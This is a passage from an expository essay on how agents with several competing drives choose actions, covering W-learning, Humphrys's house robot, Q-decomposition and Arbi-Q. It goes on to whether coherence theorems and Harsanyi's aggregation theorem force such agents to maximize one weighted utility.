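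If all modules choose from the same list of actions, they can look up their losses immediately. In this *negotiated* version, a random module leads at first, and any module that would lose more than the leader's W takes over. Suppose module 1 leads with *a* in the original example. Module 2 would lose 9, so it takes over with *c*. Module 1 would now lose 10, so it takes the lead back and keeps it, because module 2 would lose only 9. The agent ends up with *a*, even though *b* has a smaller worst loss, because neither module suggested *b*. Humphrys therefore recommends in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* that all the actions be compared directly when the modules share them. He also notes that W-learning ignores how many modules would lose, so one module losing 0.5 outweighs three losing 0.3 each.

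W-learning can prevent dithering without a special bias toward staying put. In a simplified analysis based on Humphrys, *Related work*, each step that a module isn't in control delays its reward by one step. If an animal is standing at food and the next bite is worth R, the hunger module loses (1 − γ)R by waiting a step, where γ is the discount factor. If the next sip is worth T and the water is *d* steps away, the thirst module loses only (1 − γ)γᵈT. The animal keeps eating until R falls below γᵈT. With γ = 0.9, this threshold is 35% of T if the water is 10 steps away and 4% if it is 30 steps away. The animal therefore stays longer when the walk is longer, an adjustment that a fixed bias can't make. But if γ is too low, the animal will stay at the food while its thirst becomes dangerous.

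Minimizing the worst loss differs from maximizing a total in a way that matters for money pumps. Here is a made-up agent with three modules and three places to go:

| | Field | Pond | Den |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Thirst | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Fear | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If only the field and the pond are available, the agent goes to the field, because thirst and fear would each lose 2 there, while hunger would lose 4 at the pond. Between the pond and the den it picks the pond, because thirst would lose 4 in the den. Between the den and the field it picks the den, because fear would lose 4 in the field. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle even though its state hasn't changed. Under the summing rule, all three places score 6 and the agent is indifferent. Such a cycle requires at least three modules, because with two modules and two options the worst-loss rule always agrees with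 the sum.

### Humphrys's house robot

Humphrys compared several of these methods in a simulated house. A robot had to vacuum dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its plug. An overall score gave it 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, took away 1 for getting in the family's way, and included smaller amounts for other events. He reports the best result of each method in points per 100 steps:

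| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner rewarded with the overall score | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, each module seeing only what concerns it | 13.4 |
| Modules plus a learned switch that chooses among them | 13.6 |
| W-learning, modules seeing everything when they compete | 14.9 |
| Highest single Q-value | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

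The single learner had to handle 1.2 million possible states, with nine actions in each. It used small neural networks to estimate its Q-values and never came close to the best possible behavior. A module for dirt needs as input only where the nearest dirt is and whether the bag is full. The eight modules in the negotiated version stored 1,440 values in total, whereas a complete table of states and actions would need 10.8 million.

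Humphrys was surprised that the highest-value rule came second. He had expected it to do badly because it ignores small detours that would greatly help another module. He thinks such opportunities were rare in the house, because two directions that were almost equally good for one module were usually similar for the others too. He did not test the summing rule, but predicted that it would favor safe actions and might dither, and that a module facing an irreversible loss could fail to outweigh the rest.

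A dirt module that gets a reward of 0.5 for each piece of dirt learns the same behavior as one that gets 1, but it has less influence on the other modules. For the three kinds of W-learning and the highest-value rule, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to search for good combinations of reward sizes, judging each combination by the overall score. He didn't tune the single learner this way, so the scores of those four methods overstate the advantage of separate modules. He didn't tune the learned switch either, because the modules' reward sizes don't affect it, and it still scored more than twice as much as the single learner.

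In the best robot, picking up dirt earned its module a reward of 0.87 and putting out a fire earned its module 0.34, although the overall score gave five times as much credit for a fire as for a piece of dirt. The search had chosen these rewards because they produced good results when the modules competed, not because they reflected how much each task mattered in the house. The finished robot contained no overall score, so in Spurrett's terms the score was an ultimate scale, while the scale on which the modules compared their losses was proximal.

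### When adding values means maximizing one total

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked out when an agent should choose actions by summing its modules' Q-values. Each module sends its Q-values for all possible actions to a central arbiter, which picks the action with the highest sum. This produces the best behavior for the agent as a whole if each module learns with Sarsa, but not if each uses Q-learning.

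Q-learning can cause a problem because it calculates each module's values as if that module will choose every action after the current one. Suppose there is food one step to the left and water one step to the right, each worth 1, and taking either makes the other disappear. With γ = 0.9, the hunger module's values are 1 for going left, 0 for going right and 0.9 for waiting, since the value of waiting is calculated as if the agent will go left next. The thirst module's values for left and right are the reverse, and its value for waiting is also 0.9. The sums are 1 for left, 1 for right and 1.8 for waiting, so the agent waits at every step and never eats or drinks.

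A module that uses Sarsa instead moves its estimate toward

its reward + γ × (its Q-value for the action the agent actually takes next).

If the agent keeps waiting, neither module gets any reward, so both learn that waiting is worth close to 0, and the agent moves. Summing this formula over all modules gives the total reward plus γ times the sum of the next Q-values. This is the Sarsa formula for a single agent that receives all the rewards, so the summed values are the values of the total reward. If the modules have learned accurate values for the agent's behavior, and the agent always picks the action with the highest sum, it maximizes the expected total reward. It is as much a maximizer as an agent with a single reward, even though it stores separate values for each module.

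Storing each drive's values separately can still make learning easier. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) use the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can be in 25³ = 15,625 arrangements. A module for food can ignore the wolf and a module for the wolf can ignore the food, so each has only 25² = 625 arrangements to learn about.

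### Four needs and 30,000 steps

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether separate modules help an agent keep its needs in balance. Their simulated agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and could see only the squares around it. Its four internal variables started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell a little on every step. The agent had to learn during a single life of 30,000 steps.

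One version used a single neural network whose reward was the reduction in D, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one variable, and took the action with the highest summed Q-value. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. The researchers chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network.

In the first test, Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the agents spent exploring. Learning agents usually take random actions early on, because otherwise they may stick with the first tolerable behavior they find. The single network did better with longer periods of random exploration, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random exploration. They suggest that when the agent acts on one drive, the other modules gain experience too. When the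 agent goes to the water because it is thirsty, the hunger module also learns what is there.

In the second test, halfway through the agent's life, they fixed one variable at 20, a level it had never reached. The single network lost control of the other three variables and showed no clear recovery. The modular agent kept them close to their set points.

This second result is weaker evidence for separate modules than it seems, because the two versions had different reward formulas. With the exponents that Dulberg and colleagues used, D for the single network is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations, while each module's drive is the square of its own deviation. A variable fixed at 20 stays 15 away from its set point. Suppose the agent brings another variable from 2 away to 1 away. The module for that variable gets a reward of 2² − 1² = 3, while the single network gets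 √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 0.03. The single network therefore got almost no reward for meeting the other needs, and it might have coped much better if its formula had added up the squares. This objection applies less to the exploration result, because all four needs started equally far from their set points, and while they remain about equal, the two formulas differ mainly by a constant factor.

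A follow-up in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), again found that modular agents explored without special encouragement and coped better with a changing environment. They also did better as the number of needs grew.

These agents still depend on a common scale, because they add up their modules' values. In the 2022 experiment, those values were comparable from the start because every need had the same set point, starting level and reward formula. Since the modules used Q-learning, the sum was not exactly the value of one total reward, but the agent still chose the action with the highest sum. The experiments therefore support learning about each drive separately, but leave open whether an agent could also resolve conflicts between drives without a shared unit.

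### Modules with mismatched rewards

Simpkins and Isbell tested what happens when modules' rewards are on different scales. They wanted programmers to be able to combine modules written by different people, which may use very different reward sizes. Their rabbit's food module received 1 for eating and −0.1 for any other step. Its wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for any other step. They trained an agent that summed Sarsa values, first with these rewards and then with all the wolf module's rewards multiplied by 10. As in the three-action example, the multiplication didn't change the wolf module's ranking of actions, but the agent settled at a lower score because it gave too much weight to avoiding the wolf.

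Their own method, *Arbi-Q*, was unaffected because it adds an arbiter that learns which module to follow in each state without using the modules' Q-values. For instance, the arbiter can learn to follow the wolf module when the wolf is near and the food module when it isn't. When the modules' reward scales matched, Arbi-Q did about as well as summing the Q-values.

Arbi-Q removes the need for a common scale between the modules by giving the arbiter a scale of its own. The arbiter's reward is 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Compared with an uneventful step, a meal gains 0.5 and meeting the wolf loses 0.5, so one extra meal makes up for being eaten once, after which the rabbit reappears elsewhere on the grid. These hand-chosen numbers are a utility function over the events that matter to the two modules. Simpkins and Isbell accept this drawback partly because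 of an impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can ignore the modules' scales and also have several other reasonable properties.

Arbi-Q also can't choose a compromise action that no module suggested, so it would never pick *b* in the three-action example. Its arbiter may need the whole grid as input, which reduces the savings from splitting up the problem. Simpkins and Isbell mention earlier work in which summing beat negotiated W-learning on problems like the rabbit's, so the rule that won in Humphrys's house is not the best everywhere.

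### Drives in recent agents

In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), Guidi, Shan and colleagues propose an architecture for drones and similar machines in which an internal state, such as the battery level, influences the agent's priorities. The agent learns the values of actions and, separately, which radio signals predict good or bad outcomes, much as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. The signals then bias its choice of action. In simulations, agents with this bias adapted faster than agents that learned only from the results of their actions. Both kinds of learning contribute to the same choice, and neither serves a separate drive.

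Other researchers have built agents on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Since 2023, some of these agents have had simulated desires that guide what they do during the day. In a 2025 version, the language model rates psychological factors from 0 to 10 and updates the ratings after each action.

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, adopt these ratings for GEMS, which simulates a person's everyday behavior in a 3D environment. One part of GEMS pursues a goal, usually one that the user has set. It has the language model propose several actions, imagine their consequences, and score how well each would serve the goal. Another part looks for habits that fit the situation, drawing on a collection of 571 that the researchers compiled from studies of human behavior. An arbiter then gives each action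 the score

U = w × (value for the goal) + (1 − w) × (strength of the habit),

and the agent performs the action with the highest U. The weight *w* equals ρ(1 − F), where ρ is the simulated person's general preference for goal-directed behavior and F rises with stress, exhaustion and mental load.

Suppose a person's goal is to finish a report, and ρ is 0.8. Writing has a goal value of 0.9 and no habit strength. Checking the phone has a goal value of 0.3 and a habit strength of 0.9. If the person is relaxed and F is 0, *w* is 0.8, so writing scores 0.72 and checking the phone scores 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42. If stress raises F to 0.5, *w* falls to 0.4. Writing then scores 0.36 and checking the phone scores 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.66, so the person checks the phone.

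Bao and colleagues call U the "overall drive" of an action, but GEMS has no separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, that compete for control. Stress and exhaustion only shift the weight between goals and habits, and the agent always takes the action with the highest weighted total. Habit strength measures how readily a situation triggers an action, not how good the outcome will be, so the agent isn't an expected utility maximizer in the usual sense. Bao and colleagues built GEMS to be believable, and in their evaluations, which included studies with 94 human participants, it seemed more human than earlier agents. They did not test how well it would meet several competing needs.

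## What coherence arguments prove about an agent with many drives

Some of the agents described so far don't maximize expected utility. Humphrys's worst-loss rule can give an agent circular preferences, and Bryson's simulated animal never compares safety with mating on a single scale. According to the coherence arguments, such agents will end up losing something they want. Whether they do depends on what they care about and on how far ahead they look.

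### Dominated strategies

Omohundro pointed out that an agent with circular preferences can waste its resources even if nobody exploits it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy driving in circles. He also noted that a system made of many parts is often irrational as a whole because two or more of its parts, each rational on its own, are in conflict. Such conflict could cause the same behavior in an agent with many drives.

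The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He calls a strategy *dominated* if the agent could have followed another one that does strictly better. For example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with and the same number of oranges. She is worse off however much she values oranges relative to apples. Yudkowsky argues that if no set of relative values could explain all of someone's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would have left them with more of one fruit and no less of any other.

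The same reasoning applies to hunger and thirst if we replace the apples with seed and the oranges with water. It allows an agent to want both, as long as it trades one for the other at a consistent rate.

Yudkowsky uses similar examples to argue that beliefs should follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They are offered 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for 1 apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and they lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

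He also turns a version of Allais's puzzle into a trap. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether such a person gets to play, and a switch sets the prize to either the sure million or the 90% gamble. The switch starts at the sure million. Before the toss, the choice is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to flip the switch. If they win the toss, the choice is between a sure million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to flip it back. They have then spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. The trap also depends on a lack of foresight, because a person who expected to flip the switch back would not have paid the first penny.

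Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. For the real argument, he cites mathematical results, mainly the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald.

### What the theorems assume

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems that people cite in this debate and reconstructs the argument based on them. The first premise is that a theorem shows agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximizing expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent these systems as maximizing expected utility. Thornley objects that there is no such theorem.

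Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that preferences satisfying the four axioms can be represented by a utility function. It does not mention dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form but derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, while von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Neither theorem establishes what happens to an agent that violates the axioms.

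The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. Suppose a thirsty mouse can't tell whether the cat is awake, and its options have these made-up scores:

| Strategy | Cat awake | Cat asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt | 0 | 0 |
| Drink | −10 | 10 |
| Freeze | −6 | 2 |

Tossing a coin between bolting and drinking gives an average of −5 if the cat is awake and 5 if it is asleep. Freezing is worse in both cases, so it is dominated. Freezing is also never the best option, whatever probability the mouse assigns to the cat being asleep. Drinking is best if that probability is above one half, and bolting is best if it is below. The theorem is that, in general, a strategy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a probability above zero.

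But the table already gives each outcome a single score. Whoever made it decided that being caught is as bad as a drink is good, and separate drives might not make that kind of comparison. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. We can therefore use it to work out how a mouse should act when it is unsure about the cat, but not to prove that the mouse must put thirst and fear on one scale.

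Thornley similarly complains that Omohundro overlooked completeness in a 2007 paper that tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses alone. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so the case for expected utility depends heavily on whether an agent with incomplete preferences must lose anything. Thornley argues that it need not, provided it takes account of the options it has already turned down.

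### A dispute about a definition

Several readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Under Yudkowsky's looser definition, a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behavior must have a corresponding kind of consistency. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also includes results that derive a mathematical structure from consistent choices or beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is one of these, so coherence theorems do exist in this broader sense.

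Thornley responded that people may use the term however they like, but the argument about AI still needs a theorem showing that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He holds that, on any reading of the looser formula, the theorem either doesn't exist or doesn't support the conclusion. He seems to be right. One of his critics ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing only about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

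The same critic proved a small theorem that does start from the avoidance of losses. Suppose a mouse has a price for every swap, and no trader can profit from a series of swaps that leaves the mouse with what it started with. If the mouse would pay 3 crumbs to swap seed for water and 2 crumbs to swap water for shelter, it must demand at least 5 crumbs to swap shelter for seed. Otherwise a trader could make all three swaps and keep the difference. The mouse's strict preferences therefore can't form a cycle.

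Thornley accepted this theorem but pointed out that ruling out cycles is much less than establishing a utility function. Thornley also noted that the theorem assumes the mouse has a price for every swap, which amounts to completeness, and that these prices stay the same over time. An animal whose thirst rises during the day doesn't meet the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

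### Utility functions that fit any behavior

As the robot twitching on the floor showed, some utility function fits any behavior. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a general recipe for finding one. Take any *policy*, meaning a rule that picks an action after each possible history of events. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

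An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and no action can score higher.

The recipe needs to be corrected so that the function awards nothing after the agent first departs from its policy. Without this correction, the policy may not be optimal. Suppose a moth's policy is to fly into a candle on the third step. If it follows the policy, it scores 3 points and dies. If it turned away, it would lose the third point but could go on to score many more.

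With this correction, the recipe covers every agent in the earlier examples, including one that pays to trade in a circle. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares such an agent to a person who pays to fly to Paris and back. She ends up where she started, but she hasn't wasted her money if she wanted the trip. Likewise, an agent that cares about whole histories might want its circular trades.

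Shah concludes that coherence alone doesn't make an agent pursue goals. A robot whose motors run on random numbers maximizes a utility function constructed by his recipe, but if it breaks down, nothing in it will try to arrange a repair. A robot with the goal of twitching as much as possible might acquire resources to keep itself going. Both robots twitch and both maximize some utility function, so the existence of the function can't explain the difference between them. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply that defends a link between coherence and goals, still accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound.

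The usual answer is that the utility function shouldn't range over whole histories. If we specify in advance which things can have value, some behavior will maximize none of the allowed functions. Shah agrees that coherence arguments can have content once we add an assumption like this, such as that the agent uses some resource but doesn't value it for its own sake.

### A toy theorem about final states

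In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), the AI researchers Wentworth and Lorell study an agent that moves through a series of states up to a final time T, where only the state at time T has any value. At each step, the agent's action fully determines the next state. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so they exclude this trivial case. They prove that some policies are optimal in no other case, and they identify exactly which ones.

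A mouse that takes the persistence in the earlier foraging examples to an extreme never leaves the place where it is. The seed, the puddle and the burrow lie in a row, and the mouse could walk to a neighboring place in one step. We want to know whether any values for being at each place at dusk would make always staying put optimal. The proof follows.

1. Work backward from the end. The value of a state S at time *t* is the value of the best state reachable from it at the next step:

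   V(S, *t*) = the highest V(S′, *t* + 1) among the reachable states S′.

   A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value.

2. Look for inconsistent choices. Suppose the agent could reach both A and B from either of two states, and it goes to A from one and to B from the other. The choice of A is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the choice of B only if B is worth at least as much as A. The two must therefore have equal value. The mouse at the seed stays there although it could go to the puddle, and the mouse at the puddle stays there although it could go to the seed. So the seed and the puddle must be worth the same.

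3. Carry the equality forward to the end. Under an optimal policy, A is worth exactly as much as the final state that the agent reaches from it, and the same is true of B. If A and B have equal value, those two final states do too. Since the mouse never moves, being at the seed at dusk must be worth as much as being at the puddle at dusk.

4. Link the equalities together. The same reasoning shows that the puddle is worth as much as the burrow. It follows that the seed is worth as much as the burrow, although the mouse can't walk between them in a single step.

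All three final states are now linked, so the mouse's behavior is optimal only if it makes no difference where the mouse is at dusk.

Conversely, if some final states remain unlinked, we can sort the states into groups of equal value, rank the groups by which ones the policy chooses over others, and number them in that order. The policy is optimal if those numbers are the states' values. For instance, a mouse that moves from the puddle to the seed but otherwise stays put acts optimally if the seed and the burrow are worth 1 and the puddle is worth 0.

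This proof doesn't involve anyone offering the mouse a trade, so it avoids the objection that money pumps are irrelevant because nobody will try to run one. The theorem also extends to policies that are only approximately optimal. However, it doesn't cover uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell explain that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, because earlier states then no longer have well-defined values. The theorem also doesn't derive probabilities, which a full argument for expected utility would have to do.

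The argument requires that nothing before the final time has value. If we could assign rewards freely at every step, we could again make any policy optimal. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a real constraint on agents that act now to influence the distant future. An agent that violates it can still be a maximizer, but mainly of near-term outcomes.

Most drives concern immediate needs. A mouse that stays at the seed all day may be doing well because it is eating, but a theorem that applies only to its position at dusk doesn't capture this. To judge such a mouse, we need a restriction somewhere between final states and whole histories. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is one candidate. It counts every step, but its formula for distance from the set points is fixed, so we can't adjust it afterward to fit what the animal did.

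The dithering animal from the earlier example does badly by this standard. After 22 steps it had taken only one bite and one sip, leaving its hunger at 69 and its thirst at 67. In that time it could have taken six bites, walked to the water and taken six sips. Its hunger would then have been 44 and its thirst 42, both 25 lower, and the walk back to the food would raise each by only 10. The animal did worse on both drives although no one was exploiting it. As Yudkowsky notes, the penny in his examples can stand for wasted time.

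### Vouchers for tonight

The next example separates the effect of changing drives from the effect of shortsightedness. An agent holds a meal voucher that it can redeem only tonight. A trader charges one coin to swap it for a drink voucher, and one coin to swap it back. The agent makes a swap whenever hunger overtakes thirst or thirst overtakes hunger.

| Time | Stronger drive | Voucher after trading | Coins left |
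|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Hunger | Meal | 10 |
| 10:00 | Thirst | Drink | 9 |
| 12:00 | Hunger | Meal | 8 |
| 14:00 | Thirst | Drink | 7 |
| 16:00 | Hunger | Meal | 6 |

After four swaps, or any even number, the agent holds the voucher it started with and has lost one coin per swap. Refusing every trade would have been better, provided that the agent wants coins for something. If coins were worthless to it, it would have lost nothing of value, and its behavior would not be at fault under the toy theorem either. Its choices would be optimal if, for example, ending the day with a meal voucher had a value of 1 and ending it with a drink voucher had a value of 0.

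The agent's preferences are not cyclic, because its ranking changes only when its drives do. The same is true of the mouse that drinks, eats and drinks again. The agent's mistake is to use its present hunger and thirst to value something it will consume tonight.

Now suppose the agent receives a new voucher at each of the four trading times, always for whatever it needs less, and can redeem it immediately. At 10:00 it is thirsty and gets a meal voucher, so it pays a coin to swap it for a drink voucher and has a drink. At noon it is hungry and gets a drink voucher, so it pays a coin to swap again and has a meal. By 16:00 it has again paid four coins, but it has had two drinks when it was thirsty and two meals when it was hungry, so these were ordinary purchases. Someone who saw only the payments and the direction of each swap could not tell the two cases apart. Whether the coins are wasted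 depends on whether the agent consumes what it buys before its drives change again.

The original agent could also avoid its losses by predicting tonight's needs. If it expects to be more hungry than thirsty, it keeps the meal voucher all day. If it started with a drink voucher, it would pay one coin for the meal voucher and then stop trading. It still has two separate drives and can still let the stronger one decide, but it compares the drives it expects to have tonight.

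An agent with many drives might sometimes pay to swap one item for another and then pay again to swap back. Suppose it holds a meal voucher for tonight, when it will need a drink more if the afternoon is hot and a meal more if it isn't. The right voucher is worth 10 coins and the wrong one nothing. In the morning, the agent puts the chance of heat at 60%, so a drink voucher is worth 6 coins on average and a meal voucher 4, and it pays a coin to swap. If the forecast then unexpectedly falls to 30%, the meal voucher is worth 7 and the drink voucher 3, so it pays again to swap back. Each payment was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. But if it had known that a better forecast was coming and that it could still trade afterward, it should have waited, because it can't use either voucher before tonight.

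A defender of the agent that swaps all day could argue, as with the trip to Paris, that the agent may enjoy holding a voucher that matches its current drive and pays for that enjoyment. We could test this by offering it a lock in the morning that prevents all further trades. An agent that enjoys swapping should refuse the lock, even if it is free. An agent that would pay a coin for the lock expects its later trades to be a waste by its present standards. We can explain either response by inventing a utility function afterward, but we can predict the response only if we specify the function beforehand.

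Looking ahead helps less when an agent's preferences are cyclic. The worst-loss agent with modules for hunger, thirst and fear preferred the field to the pond, the pond to the den, and the den to the field. If it held a voucher for the field, a trader could sell it the den, then the pond, and then the field again, collecting a coin each time. The agent might refuse some of these trades if it foresaw the whole series, but a trader who rearranged the offers as Gustafsson does could still get it to pay.

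The cycle comes from the worst-loss rule, because an option's worst loss under that rule depends on the alternative. The three drives alone don't cause it. With the same modules, the summing rule leaves the agent indifferent among the three places, so it has no reason to pay for any of the swaps.

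## When several drives must reduce to one weighted sum

In the example of the field, the pond and the den, adding up the drives' values avoided the cycle that the worst-loss rule had created. The economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that under certain conditions a weighted sum is the only possible rule, leaving only the weights to choose. He was concerned with combining the preferences of different people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the same theorem to a single agent with competing objectives, which could be hunger and thirst.

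### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. Each drive ranks gambles in a way that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The agent as a whole does so too.
3. Whenever every drive is indifferent between two gambles, the agent is also indifferent. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that the agent's value for any gamble *p* is

V(*p*) = c + w₁V₁(*p*) + w₂V₂(*p*) + …,

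where V₁ and V₂ are the expected utilities of the gamble for each drive, c is a constant, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed. Pitis points out that the same weights apply in every state. A meal can still count for more when a mouse is starving, because V₁ assigns it a higher value then. But the rate at which the agent exchanges a unit of V₁ for a unit of V₂ never changes.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem with an example of two people sharing fruit. The proof also works for a mouse with two drives, hunger and thirst. Let *h* be the utility of some seed for hunger, from 0 for none to 1 for a full meal, and let *t* be the utility of some water for thirst on a similar scale. Let V(*h*, *t*) be the mouse's value for getting both, with V(0, 0) = 0.

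First, compare two coin flips. One gives the mouse both the seed and the water on heads and nothing on tails. The other gives it only the seed on heads and only the water on tails. Hunger has an even chance of *h* in both cases, and thirst has an even chance of *t*. Each drive is therefore indifferent, so the agent must be too:

½V(*h*, *t*) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(*h*, 0) + ½V(0, *t*).

Since V(0, 0) is 0, V(*h*, *t*) = V(*h*, 0) + V(0, *t*).

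Next, consider the seed alone. By the definition of the scale, a snack with utility *h* is exactly as good for hunger as a chance *h* of a full meal. Thirst gets nothing either way, so the agent is again indifferent, and V(*h*, 0) = *h* × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to water. If we write w₁ for V(1, 0) and w₂ for V(0, 1), we get

V(*h*, *t*) = w₁*h* + w₂*t*.

The weights come from the preferences of the whole agent. If the mouse is indifferent between a full meal and a 50% chance of a full drink, the weight on food, w₁, is half the weight on drink, w₂.

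This proof assumes that the mouse could get seed without water and water without seed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption in 1955 but didn't state it until 1992. The theorem holds without this assumption, but the weights may no longer be unique. If the mouse could eat only a fruit that always gave hunger and thirst equal utility, weights of 1 and 2 would produce the same choices as weights of 2 and 1.

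The three premises also allow negative weights. Pitis gives the example of a group that deliberately reverses a sociopath's ranking of the options when everyone else is indifferent. We can exclude such cases by requiring the agent to prefer any option that is better for one drive and no worse for the others.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem presupposes that we can compare one person's utility with another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk hold that it neither presupposes nor implies this. Harsanyi himself thought a rational person must act *as if* they made such comparisons. For drives, this means the weights describe how the whole agent trades food for water. They need not correspond to any quantity inside the agent, so the common scale may be only what Spurrett calls ultimate.

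### What each premise requires of a drive

The first premise requires each drive to rank gambles, and a drive's current strength alone doesn't provide such a ranking. In Lorenz's model, a reservoir has a level, but nothing determines whether a sure snack is better than a one-in-three chance of a feast. A learning module does rank such gambles, because its Q-values are expected rewards.

A weighted sum can favor a balanced diet because it adds utilities, not amounts of food and water. Suppose the utilities for hunger and thirst are the square roots of the number of crumbs and sips, respectively. With both weights set to 1, 9 crumbs and no water give a total of 3, while 4 crumbs and 4 sips give 2 + 2 = 4. But the same square root makes the agent cautious about gambles on food, since 4 crumbs for sure (utility 2) beat an even chance of 9 crumbs or nothing (expected utility 1.5). Gustafsson and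 Kowalczyk consider this link between balance and caution an important consequence of the theorem.

Pareto indifference requires that nothing matter to the agent except its drives. Suppose two seed patches are equally good for every drive, but a mouse strictly prefers the one it is already in. This preference violates the premise. We could count a tendency to stay put as another drive, but if we add a drive for every exception, the premise no longer rules anything out.

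Pitis also points out a hidden requirement that all the drives use the same probabilities. In a made-up example, the left path leads to either seed or water. The hunger module gives seed an 80% chance, and the thirst module gives water an 80% chance. Each item is worth 1 to the matching module and 0 to the other, so both modules value the left path at 0.8. The right path leads to a fruit worth 0.6 to each. Both modules rank the left path higher, but their probabilities can't both be correct. Whatever the true chance *q* of seed, going left is worth *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 in total, and going right is worth 1.2.

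Earlier economists had found that Harsanyi's result fails when people's probabilities differ. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler recovered it by applying the Pareto condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

Q-learning modules with identical information about the world can still make conflicting assumptions about the future, because each calculates its values as if it will control the agent. This is why the agent in the earlier example, based on Russell and Zimdars's work, waited forever.

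### Three actions and a coin flip

Suppose an agent's two drives assign these values to three actions:

| | Seed | Puddle | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Thirst | 0 | 10 | 6 |

An agent that alternates between the seed and the puddle gets an average of 5 for each drive. It could get 6 for each by always taking the fruit, so alternating is *Pareto-dominated*, meaning another available option is better for at least one drive and worse for none. A winner-take-all agent can alternate this way if each drive is strongest in turn, because the fruit is neither drive's first choice.

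Suppose a seed gives an animal 10 units of food, a puddle gives 10 units of water, and a fruit gives 6 units of each. If the animal maximizes a weighted sum, with weight *w* on hunger and 1 − *w* on thirst, the seed is worth 10*w*, the puddle 10(1 − *w*) and the fruit 6. The fruit is best if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the seed is best above that range, and the puddle is best below it. Alternating between the seed and the puddle is never optimal, because it averages 5 whatever the weights. If an agent can choose at random between its options, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum. The complete class theorem uses the same mathematics, with possible states of the world, such as a cat being awake or asleep, in place of hunger and thirst.

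How much an agent loses by ignoring the fruit depends on how often it meets such an option. The calculations about compromise actions for robots suggested that the loss is sometimes tiny.

A rule that isn't a weighted sum can also pick the fruit. For example, an agent could maximize the lower of its drives' expected values, which is 6 for the fruit and 0 for the seed or the puddle. But this rule has a problem if the fruit is gone. The agent is then indifferent between the seed and the puddle, yet strictly prefers a coin flip between them to either one, because the flip gives each drive an expected value of 5.

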